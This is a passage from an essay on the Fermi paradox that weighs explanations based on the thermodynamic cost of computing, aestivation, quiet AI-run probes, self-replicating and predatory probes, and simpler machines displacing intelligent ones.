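One possible reason is the cost of computing. A computer that erases a bit of information, for example by resetting a memory cell, must give off a minimum amount of heat. This minimum is Landauer's limit:

E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat, and k is the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy. Halving the temperature doubles the number of bits that a joule of energy can erase.

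| Surroundings | Temperature | Bits that one joule can erase |
|---|---|---|
| A warm room | 300 kelvin | 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| The cosmic background radiation today | 2.7 kelvin | 3.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| The background in about 270 billion years | 10<sup>-8</sup> kelvin | 1.0 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| The coldest the background will ever get | 2.7 × 10<sup>-30</sup> kelvin | 3.9 × 10<sup>52</sup> |

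Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, propose that advanced civilisations migrate to the outer edge of the galaxy, where the cold lets computers run more efficiently. They start from Dick's Intelligence Principle, which holds that maintaining and improving knowledge and intelligence is the central driving force of cultural evolution. A civilisation that followed this principle would want to get as much computation as possible from its energy. Starlight warms everything in the inner galaxy. In the outermost regions, the temperature of a large object falls as 1/√R, where R is distance from the galactic centre, so the computation possible per joule rises as √R.

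The outer galaxy also has fewer supernovae, but matter eventually becomes too scarce for a civilisation to move any farther out. Ćirković and Bradbury expect these civilisations to be compact, more like city-states than empires, and hard to detect from Earth. They suggest looking for signs of engineering at the edges of nearby spiral galaxies.

They describe the gain in efficiency beyond about 33,000 light-years from the galactic centre as considerable, but a simple calculation suggests that it is small. With their figure for the energy of starlight near the Sun, a large black object drifting between the stars here would already cool to about 3.5 kelvin. Moving it to where only the background radiation warmed it, at 2.7 kelvin, would give less than 30% more computation per joule. A working computer also heats itself, which makes its location matter even less.

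Ćirković and Bradbury say the most controversial of their eight assumptions is that civilisations will tend to maximise the efficiency of their information processing, whatever their biology or culture. They argue that civilisations devoted to pleasure or to achievement would want as much computing as possible. Wanting more computing also gives a civilisation a reason to expand, since a second star like its own would double its energy supply. They reply that spreading across the galaxy would gain it little, because signals between the parts would take so long.

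Their explanation has the advantage that the same physics applies to every civilisation, but physics gives them only an incentive to migrate. A civilisation that ignored this incentive, or moved to the galaxy's edge and still sent probes inwards, could fill the rest of it.

John Smart's transcension hypothesis takes the preference for compactness further. As Ivliev describes it, advanced civilisations turn inward to dense, efficient computation instead of spreading. Because no signal travels faster than light, the parts of a compact machine can work together much faster than parts light-years apart. Ivliev objects that a single catastrophe could destroy a civilisation concentrated in one place. Such a civilisation could devote nearly all its resources to computing at home and still send out a few backups. Expansion would be ruled out entirely only if computing at home were a better use of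 every unit of resources.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that civilisations wait for the universe to cool. They call this aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation. A civilisation first expands to secure raw materials, then shuts down almost everything until computing takes less energy.

As space expands, the background radiation cools. After about 1.4 trillion years it will be colder than a faint radiation associated with the expansion itself. That fainter radiation sets a permanent minimum temperature. A joule of energy will then be enough to erase 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits as it can now. Converting the Earth's mass into energy then would power more computation than converting the whole observable universe today.

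The practical gain would be smaller. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that below about 10<sup>-8</sup> kelvin, quantum effects limit error correction more than heat does, so a civilisation might start computing once the universe cools to that temperature. The same amount of energy would still allow about 270 million times as much computation as it does now. They acknowledge that a computer can avoid most erasures by keeping its intermediate results and then running the calculation backwards to clear them. But it would still have to erase some bits to correct errors and create new memory.

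Stopping stars from wasting energy would be very visible, but Sandberg and colleagues argue that an aestivating civilisation able to convert matter into energy would gain little by doing so, because a typical star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass during its life. Some civilisations would gain more by preventing collisions between galaxies, or by moving galaxies together before the expansion of space separates them. Astronomers see no sign of either. Sandberg and colleagues infer that any aestivating civilisations near us either want nothing from beyond their own galaxy or group of galaxy clusters, or do not mind their regions losing contact with one another.

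They also recognise that one impatient civilisation would break the explanation. They answer that aestivating civilisations would leave machines to guard their resources, and that these machines might stop anyone else from launching self-replicating probes. The galaxy would then already be occupied, as with an enforced zoo, and we must have overlooked the guards.

A more basic objection is that waiting may gain nothing. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that erasing a bit moves a fixed amount of entropy, or disorder, somewhere else. The energy cost in Landauer's limit applies if the entropy goes into surroundings that already have as much disorder as their energy allows. The background radiation is like this, but much of the universe is not. If a store of matter has entropy S and could hold at most S<sub>max</sub>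 without gaining energy, the number of bits it can be used to erase is

(S<sub>max</sub> − S) / (k ln 2)

The background temperature does not appear in this formula. Suppose a civilisation has a hot tank and a cold tank. An engine running between them can power the erasures and put the entropy into the cold tank until both tanks reach the same temperature. The civilisation can erase the same number of bits whether it does this today or in a trillion years.

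Bennett and colleagues found that waiting helps only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter within reach and used up every such difference. All that is then left to exploit is the difference between its matter and the colder background. If the matter has temperature T<sub>R</sub> and heat capacity C (the heat needed to warm it by one degree), and the background has temperature T, the civilisation can erase

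N = C / (k ln 2) × (T<sub>R</sub>/T − 1 − ln(T<sub>R</sub>/T))

bits. With matter at 300 kelvin, waiting for the background to cool from 3 kelvin to 0.3 raises N about tenfold. The case for aestivation is therefore sound for an exhausted universe, but ours is still full of burning stars. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling background is actually another reason to take control of as much matter as possible.

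They warn that their model leaves out some effects of the expansion of space, which could undermine both sides' calculations. But unless someone finds a flaw in their reply, civilisations have no physical reason to wait, and aestivation would be only a preference, which is unlikely to be universal.

### Minds that natural selection did not shape

In Scientific American, Rees and Livio deny that long-lived machines make the paradox much worse. They think we expect other civilisations to be aggressive and expansionist because natural selection favours the fittest. They argue that machines will not evolve by natural selection and so might lead "quiet, contemplative lives" for a billion years.

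Natural selection happens wherever things make copies of themselves, the copies differ, and the differences affect how many further copies they leave. It does not require genes. Dick describes theories that apply Darwinian principles to human culture. If machines copy themselves with variations, selection will act on them too, even if their makers designed the first ones.

Even if almost all machines limit their numbers, the descendants of a single exception could come to outnumber the rest. Suppose that 999,999 of a million machines keep their numbers steady, while the other one and its copies double every 10,000 years. After 200,000 years, its descendants are about as numerous as all the others combined. After 300,000 years, they outnumber the others by about 1,000 to 1, if they have enough material. Selection favours the machines that copy themselves most successfully, which need not be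 the most intelligent ones.

Contemplative machines could prevent this by making no copies, by checking each copy carefully enough that no variations survive, or by destroying any variants. Digital information is easy to check, so machines could do this more easily than living things. Still, the safeguards would have to work for billions of years in nearly every civilisation. Some makers might also design their machines to expand from the start.

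### Prestige and backups

Sergey Popov proposed in May 2026 that AI might prevent civilisations from spreading through the galaxy by advising them against it. According to Ivliev, who disputes the proposal, Popov argues that civilisations eventually become too complex for their members to manage, so they delegate major decisions to AI. In this argument, a rational AI will recommend against expansion if the main motives for it are prestige and romance.

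Ivliev agrees that AI might reject an expensive project meant to impress people. But he points out that what is rational depends on a civilisation's goals. If a civilisation wants to survive, preserve its knowledge or study living planets, AI might recommend sending small probes.

Ivliev believes the decisive threshold is "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", meaning industry beyond the home planet that AI can run, repair and extend with little help from living beings. He estimates, without much confidence, that humanity is 50 to 200 years from it. A civilisation that crossed the threshold could send probes carrying archives, genetic information and the means to build more machines.

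To show how cheap this would be, he calculates the energy of a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light:

½mv<sup>2</sup> = ½ × 10 kg × (3 × 10<sup>6</sup> m/s)<sup>2</sup> = 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules

Humanity uses that much energy in about two seconds. The figure covers only the probe's motion, so energy lost during the launch and any fuel for braking would add to it.

Ivliev imagines a programme that launches one probe a year for 10,000 years, enough to reach every star system within about 100 light-years. Supplying the probes' kinetic energy would take an average of 1.4 megawatts, less than a ten-millionth of the power humanity uses. If each successful probe built two or three others, there would be between a million and a billion machine sites within a few million years.

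He then gives a condition for when backups are rational:

pV > c

Here p is the chance per billion years that a local catastrophe would destroy a civilisation without backups. V is the value the civilisation places on its survival and on preserving its knowledge and biological heritage, and c is the share of its energy budget that the backups would use. Because c is tiny, Ivliev concludes that even a small p is enough to justify the backups.

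The condition assumes that V and c are in comparable units, although one is a value and the other a share of energy. It also assumes that the civilisation cares about events up to a billion years away, and would value a distant copy of its knowledge even if everyone at home died. Finally, it assumes that the backups will work and do no harm. If q is the chance that they work and r is the chance that launching them leads to disaster, the condition becomes

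pqV > c + rV

If p is 10%, q is 1%, and V is large enough to make the energy needed negligible, launching is worthwhile only if r is less than one in 1,000. A cautious civilisation might decide that self-replicating machines are more dangerous than that, however little energy they need. To reduce the danger, Ivliev proposes limiting how often the machines can copy themselves, inspecting them locally and keeping the ability to shut down each site.

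His argument works if only some civilisations meet the condition, whereas Popov's requires nearly all of them to stay at home. If only a few have reached this stage, though, they might all have decided the risk was too great.

### Whether quiet machines explain the silence

Ivliev expects these machines to be small, use little power and communicate rarely, which would make them hard to notice. But he explains the silence by concluding that no old civilisation close enough to reach us has ever crossed the threshold, because even quiet probes should by now have left some trace in or near the Solar System. He prefers this explanation to the ideas that probes are hidden here or that every civilisation refuses to send them, because it doesn't require many independent civilisations to behave alike.

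However, the inference is only as strong as our ability to find the probes. Ivliev himself says that quiet expansion may be hard to distinguish from no expansion. Suppose we start with even odds that machines from elsewhere are in the Solar System. How far those odds should fall when we find nothing depends on how likely we were to notice the machines if they were there.

| Chance that we would have noticed machines here | Chance that they are here, after finding nothing |
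|---|---|
| 99% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 1% | 49.7% |

Open settlements belong in the top row. A 10-kilogram probe belongs much closer to the bottom row, because maps of most Solar System bodies are far too coarse to show one. The quieter the machines are, the less the silence supports Ivliev's conclusion that nobody sent them.

The silence would be equally compatible with a galaxy full of such machines and with an empty one. It would therefore not be a paradox, but it would also give us no reason to believe the machines exist. Thorough searches of the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits could help distinguish between these possibilities. If searches sensitive enough to detect small, inactive probes found none, Ivliev's argument for rarity would become much stronger.

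For this explanation to work, the machines would also have to stay quiet. If each site had a one in a million chance of ever starting to grow without limit, and the sites were independent, there would be about a 37% chance that none of a million sites did so. With a billion sites, at least one almost certainly would. Shared safeguards could lower the risk, but an error in their design could affect every site at once.

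## Displacement by simpler autonomous systems

A machine may be able to copy itself with much less intelligence than its makers have, since bacteria have multiplied for billions of years without brains. Most accounts of machine successors, however, assume that the machines are at least as intelligent as their makers. A simpler successor is a machine successor that maintains or copies itself but has less general intelligence than those it displaces. If such systems usually take over, an old civilisation might leave behind machinery that keeps running but never sends or answers signals.

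To explain the silence, this hypothesis needs six premises:

1. Technological civilisations usually build machines that maintain and copy themselves.
2. The copies vary, and they compete for the same energy and materials.
3. Past some point, general intelligence costs such a machine more than it returns.
4. Simpler machines therefore displace more intelligent ones, along with their makers.
5. The machines that remain neither send signals nor spread visibly.
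6. All this happens in nearly every civilisation before it launches anything that keeps expanding.

None of the writers discussed below argues for all six premises. Tipler's case for probes supports premise 1, and Ellery expects humanity to develop self-replicating technology soon. Hanson supports premise 2 in *The Great Filter*, where he suggests that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate will be outnumbered. Premises 3 and 4 come mostly from two novels. Premises 5 and 6 have the least support, because most people who write about runaway replicators expect them to spread.

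### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose that a population of intelligent machines doubles every 1.0 year. Simpler machines, which have less to build and power, double every 0.9 years. In 90 years the intelligent machines double 90 times and the simpler ones 100 times. If they started in equal numbers, the simpler machines now outnumber the others by 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,000 to 1. More generally, after t years the ratio between them has grown by a factor of

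2<sup>t(1/d<sub>1</sub> − 1/d<sub>2</sub>)</sup>

where d<sub>1</sub> is the shorter doubling time and d<sub>2</sub> the longer. Even if only one machine in a million were of the simpler kind at the start, the two kinds would be equally common after about 180 years.

Growth like this soon runs out of material. If each machine weighed a kilogram, 90 doublings of a single machine would need about 200 times the mass of the Earth. But selection can continue after the population stops growing, because machines wear out and the kind that copies itself faster supplies more of the replacements.

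Biologists have watched replicators become simpler in this way. In 1967 Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues repeatedly copied a virus's RNA in test tubes, allowing less and less time for each round. After 74 rounds the RNA had lost 83% of its length. The blog post *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) uses these shortened molecules, known as "Spiegelman's monsters", as an analogy for AI. It suggests that systems with no duty to respect human life and property might outcompete systems that have one.

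The virus could lose so much only because the experimenters supplied the enzyme that copied its RNA. Similarly, machines could lose their intelligence and survive only if nothing they needed still depended on it.

### What could stop it

Selection needs variation, which exact copying would prevent. Suppose a billion machine sites each make one copy every 1,000 years for a billion years, or 10<sup>15</sup> copies in all. Even if every copy began with an error, three independent checks that each missed one error in a million would let through an average of 0.001 errors over the whole period. However, checks against accidental errors would not stop intelligent machines from deliberately redesigning themselves.

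**Policing.** In the example that starts with one simpler machine in a million, the simpler machines would take about 120 years to reach 1% of the population, which leaves time to find and destroy them. Hanson (2008) argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. Genes coordinate within a body, and animals within a group, but they compete on larger scales. Hanson (2003) argued in a mailing-list exchange that nobody can take charge of evolution in the long run without unified control over the universe. Such control would be hard to maintain between stars but might be possible on a single planet.

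Intelligence is most useful in situations that nobody planned for. If a crisis struck every 90 years and harmed only the simpler machines, it would have to destroy 99.9% of them each time to cancel their advantage. If crises came every 900 years, that advantage would grow by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup> between them, and any survivors would quickly recover. Intelligence would then be worthwhile only if some crises killed every simple machine within reach, perhaps because an essential mineral ran out.

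The doubling times also matter only if both kinds of machine use the same resources. Bacteria can double in minutes but have not displaced animals, which live in ways that bacteria cannot. Simple machines could likewise far outnumber intelligent ones without displacing them.

### Intelligence as a passing phase

Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964) comes close to the full hypothesis. A spaceship's crew lands on a planet where machines abandoned by earlier visitors have evolved for millions of years. A scientist on board concludes that the larger and cleverer machines lost to tiny metal insects, which are almost mindless on their own but gather into clouds when threatened and use magnetic fields to erase the memories of people and computers. The insects stay on their planet. The novel illustrates how displacement might work but, as fiction, is not evidence that it happens.

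Karl Schroeder's novel *Permanence* (2002) gives a reason why intelligence might not last, which Ćirković sets out in *Permanence*, a 2005 essay on the book. Consciousness evolves to help a species deal with unforeseen problems. Once the species has mastered a problem, it no longer has to think about it, just as people throw a stone without working out its path. Intelligence is an adaptation like any other, so it disappears when it stops being useful. Descendants that live directly off their surroundings, without tools, then replace those that need technology.

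One of Schroeder's characters compares this to people who move into a swamp. With enough equipment they can drive out the crocodiles. But over millions of years some war or breakdown will stop the equipment, and the crocodiles will return, because they only have to swim and eat.

The novel describes living descendants rather than machines, and it treats the loss of consciousness, toolmaking and general intelligence as stages of one decline. These losses are separate, since a species could lose consciousness and still make tools, or lose its tools and remain intelligent. Only the loss of general intelligence supports premise 3. Ćirković also mentions the astrophysicist Vladimir Lipunov's suggestion that, if the world contains a finite amount of information, intelligence may end when it has no problems left to solve.

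Ćirković does not endorse Schroeder's explanation. He objects that a civilisation could surround itself with rings of safeguards, each taking over when the previous ones fail. If each ring were out of order 1% of the time and the rings failed independently, five rings would all be out of order together for one ten-billionth of the time, or about five weeks in a billion years. But if the species gradually lost the ability to repair machines, all the rings would fail together.

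He also notes that in mass extinctions, luck can matter more than how well a species is adapted. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) adds that the argument relies on the habitual assumption that all evolution is adaptation.

Timing is another problem. In the novel, a species may travel between the stars for millions of years before its intelligence fades. That could be long enough to cross much of the galaxy, so its descendants or its ruins should be here.

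Nick Bostrom described a related loss in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). People might hand over one mental task after another to programs that are not conscious but do the work better, until no conscious minds remain. He argued that competition can eliminate what we value even if technology keeps advancing. The resulting economy would still be highly intelligent, so his scenario does not support premise 3, and nothing in it would prevent expansion. He thought the only lasting protection might be a "singleton", a single authority strong enough to control the competition.

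### Selection at the frontier

Competition could also change a civilisation while it spreads. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled colonists who launch "seeds" towards new sites, or "oases". Each oasis goes to whoever arrives first, and nobody coordinates the expansion. He asked which behaviour would eventually dominate at the leading edge.

If one seed in 100 survives the journey, a colony that waits until it can build 1,000 seeds founds ten new colonies on average. A rival that launches as soon as it can build 100 founds only one, but its seeds leave sooner. If each generation does the same, the rival's descendants maintain their numbers and pull ahead. At the very front, therefore, only one seed from each launch survives on average, and colonies use almost all their resources for speed.

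In the model, seeds that can withstand the journey are also highly valuable. If the chance of survival falls exponentially with distance, doubling how far a seed can penetrate turns odds of one in a trillion into one in a million. A trillion ordinary seeds are therefore worth as much as a million that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate twice as far again.

Selection of this kind could remove art, leisure and curiosity from the frontier. But Hanson treats the colonists as strategic actors who adjust their behaviour to their circumstances. His model supports premise 2 but does not address whether the disadvantages of intelligence outweigh its benefits.

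According to *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a civilisation that launches directly towards distant targets goes through few generations, so competition has less chance to change its strategy. If one design gains 0.1% on another in each generation, it gains a factor of nearly 500 million over 20,000 short hops across the galaxy, but only 0.2% over two long ones.

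### Whether prudence would prevent a launch

If self-replicating probes are so hard to control, perhaps nobody builds them. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued this against Tipler in 1983. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) summarises their case that errors would pass between generations of probes with unforeseen effects. In the worst case, the probes might turn their makers and all their makers' technology into more probes. A prudent civilisation would therefore ban such probes.

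In a passage that Hanson quotes, Sagan and Newman give their own selection argument for expecting prudence. They reason that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves soon after developing weapons powerful enough to do it. The survivors, they conclude, must be peaceful in almost every state and individual, and so are the least likely to conquer the galaxy.

Tipler had already suggested building a probe's controls into the rest of its software, and he doubted that every maker would mind losing control. Forgan finds a galaxy-wide ban implausible because civilisations are not unified. Once the technology is good enough, a few people could build probes illegally. The argument from self-destruction does not remove this problem either, because a civilisation peaceful enough to survive its weapons may still contain a group that wants to explore with probes for reasons unrelated to aggression.

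If prudence succeeded everywhere, premise 1 would be false, at least for machines that could leave home. That would explain the silence without displacement. But a single failure could let probes fill the galaxy.

### Deadly probes

Replicators might also cause the silence by destroying other civilisations. In "The Great Silence" (1983), the astronomer David Brin considered probes that destroy civilisations that have recently discovered radio. He pointed out that this need happen only once, because a single launch could silence every later civilisation in the galaxy. Deadly probes therefore meet the universality requirement better than explanations that depend on each civilisation making the same choice.

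Machines built to destroy other civilisations could be quite simple, since they would need only to detect radio signals, reach the source and destroy it. They could also outlast their makers. Ellery suggests a motive for building them, based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, whether or not the other betrays it. Civilisations that know nothing of each other and expect to meet only once might reason that they should strike first.

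The Earth's survival is evidence against some versions of this hypothesis. Probes that attacked any living planet, or used any planet as raw material, would have had billions of years to find ours. Probes that wait until they detect radio signals might not have reached us yet. A probe at the nearest star, about 4 light-years away, would receive our signals after about 4 years. At 10% of light speed, it would take about another 40 years to get here, so it should have arrived decades ago. At 1%, the trip would take more than 400 years.

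Deadly probes that wait for radio signals are also hard to reconcile with selection. A variant that stopped waiting and used every planet to make copies of itself would soon outnumber the rest. The probes could wait for billions of years only if they copied themselves almost exactly or destroyed their own variants. In both cases, simpler machines could not displace them.

### Probes that consume other probes

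A mutant probe might find that the easiest source of parts is another probe. Some writers have suggested that such predators could keep the population too small for us to notice. Forgan tested this with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for foxes and rabbits. At each star, the numbers of prey R and predators P change as

dR/dt = b<sub>R</sub>R(1 − R/K) − d<sub>R</sub>RP

dP/dt = b<sub>P</sub>RP − d<sub>P</sub>P

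K is the number of prey the star's resources can support, and b and d are the birth and death rates of each population.

In one of Forgan's cases, K is 20,000 probes. With his values for the other terms, the two populations settle at 1,000 prey and about 430 predators. The predators reduce the prey by 95%, but more than 1,000 probes remain at the star. Forgan then linked 500 stars and let both kinds of probe travel between them. Depending on the settings, both populations rose and fell or became steady, but large numbers of prey survived. He concluded that predators do not solve the paradox.

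In Forgan's model, predator probes can consume only other probes. In *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, Chen, Ni and Ong (2022) considered this unrealistic, because a probe that has lost the ability to recognise its own kind could presumably still mine asteroids. In their model, these mutants had access to the same raw materials as the original probes, drove the originals to extinction and went on growing exponentially in number.

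This is the published model closest to premise 4. In the main example, the originals grow at a rate of 0.99 on their own and the mutants at 0.75, in arbitrary units. The mutants still win because they consume the originals. They gain this advantage by losing a function, which fits the idea that simpler systems can displace more complex ones. But nothing in the model makes the mutants less intelligent in general, and they spread through the galaxy just as the originals would have. Chen and colleagues conclude that mutation reduces the number of probes even less than Forgan thought.

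They also warn that some safety measures might backfire. Engineers might program a probe to stop gathering material if it no longer recognised its own kind. This would link recognition to gathering, so a single mutation might affect both and produce a predator that ate only the original probes. Tipler's interwoven controls would create similar links. Such predators could stop the population from growing, but in the equations the originals still survive.

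The equations ignore the distance between predator and prey. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* points out that predators start later than the probes they hunt and must stop to copy themselves. They can't catch a front that expands in every direction as fast as they travel. In a finite galaxy the front eventually reaches the edge, and the predators may then catch up. By then, one kind of probe or the other has visited almost every star.

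### Spreading or staying at home

Simpler successors either spread or stay where they originated, and both possibilities are hard to reconcile with the silence. If they spread, they should be here. Kipping's model, in which even very rare expansions fill the universe, applies to any system that spreads itself and prevents new observers from arising, whether or not it is intelligent.

If the simpler systems stay at home, they must take over before any civilisation launches a probe that spreads. Suppose that each civilisation has a constant yearly chance of being displaced and a constant yearly chance of launching, and that displacement takes 1,000 years on average. The table shows how rare launches must be for a 50% chance that no civilisation launches before it is displaced.

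| Civilisations so far | Highest chance that each launches first | Shortest average wait for a launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7% | 14,000 years |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 1.4 million years |
| 500 million | 1 in 700 million | 700 billion years |

The requirement is plausible with ten civilisations, but with 500 million, interstellar probes would have to be almost impossible to build. That difficulty alone would explain the silence, so displacement is most useful as an explanation if civilisations are already rare.

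Premises 4 and 5 also conflict. Selection removes intelligence only if machines without it copy themselves faster. The same selection favours machines that use more energy, exploit new materials and reach new places. Simple machines might not plan to expand, but a variant that happened to expand would leave more copies. The machines would stay quiet only if something physically prevented them from spreading.

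### What could remain, and where to look

Interstellar travel may be such an obstacle. A machine could thrive on its home planet by using familiar ores in the usual ways, but a probe must find materials in places its makers have never seen. Ellery argues that a self-replicating probe needs fairly capable AI, and that its makers would have to restrict that AI's other abilities to keep it safe. If travel between stars takes more intelligence than life on one planet, selection at home could remove the abilities needed to leave. Premise 5 would then be plausible even if the machines exercised no restraint. Premise 6 would still require nearly every civilisation to lose those abilities before it launched anything.

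The machines may also have come and moved on. In a mailing-list reply, Hanson (1998) suggested that a wave of colonisation may have passed the Solar System without staying long. His model predicts isolated sites like ours among large regions of unused resources, because colonists rush towards the frontier and few remain far behind it. The later model of grabby civilisations assumes instead that civilisations keep the regions they take. The 1998 suggestion also requires that nobody who fell behind ever returned for the unused material, even over billions of years.

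Small machines could be here without our noticing. But if their makers designed them to be simple and limited, like the probes Ivliev expects, they would not have displaced anything, and they would need protection against faster variants.

| Version | Main weakness | Possible traces |
|---|---|---|
| Simple machines confined to their home planets | They must win nearly everywhere before a launch | Artificial surfaces or gases on planets without active civilisations |
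| A wave that passed through | Nobody stayed or came back | Spent probes, waste, and a shortage of resources that allow fast growth |
| Deadly probes that wait for radio | Their design must not change for billions of years | Dormant machines near here, and ruins of civilisations that had just developed radio |
| Small machines living here unnoticed | Something must limit their growth | Slow mining, worn-out parts or weak heat sources on the Moon and asteroids |

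Simple autonomous systems might also emit detectable radio signals. In a 1987 paper that Ćirković discusses, the palaeontologist David Raup speculated that animals on other planets might evolve the ability to communicate by radio. Their signals could continue for much longer than those of a technological civilisation, which keeps changing how it communicates. If machines without general intelligence used radio to coordinate, astronomers might detect them and mistake them for a civilisation.

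A simple replicator found on the Moon would show that someone had once built or launched one, but it would not be enough to establish displacement, because its makers might have designed it to be simple. Evidence for displacement would look more like a fossil record, with complex machines in older deposits and their simpler descendants in newer ones.
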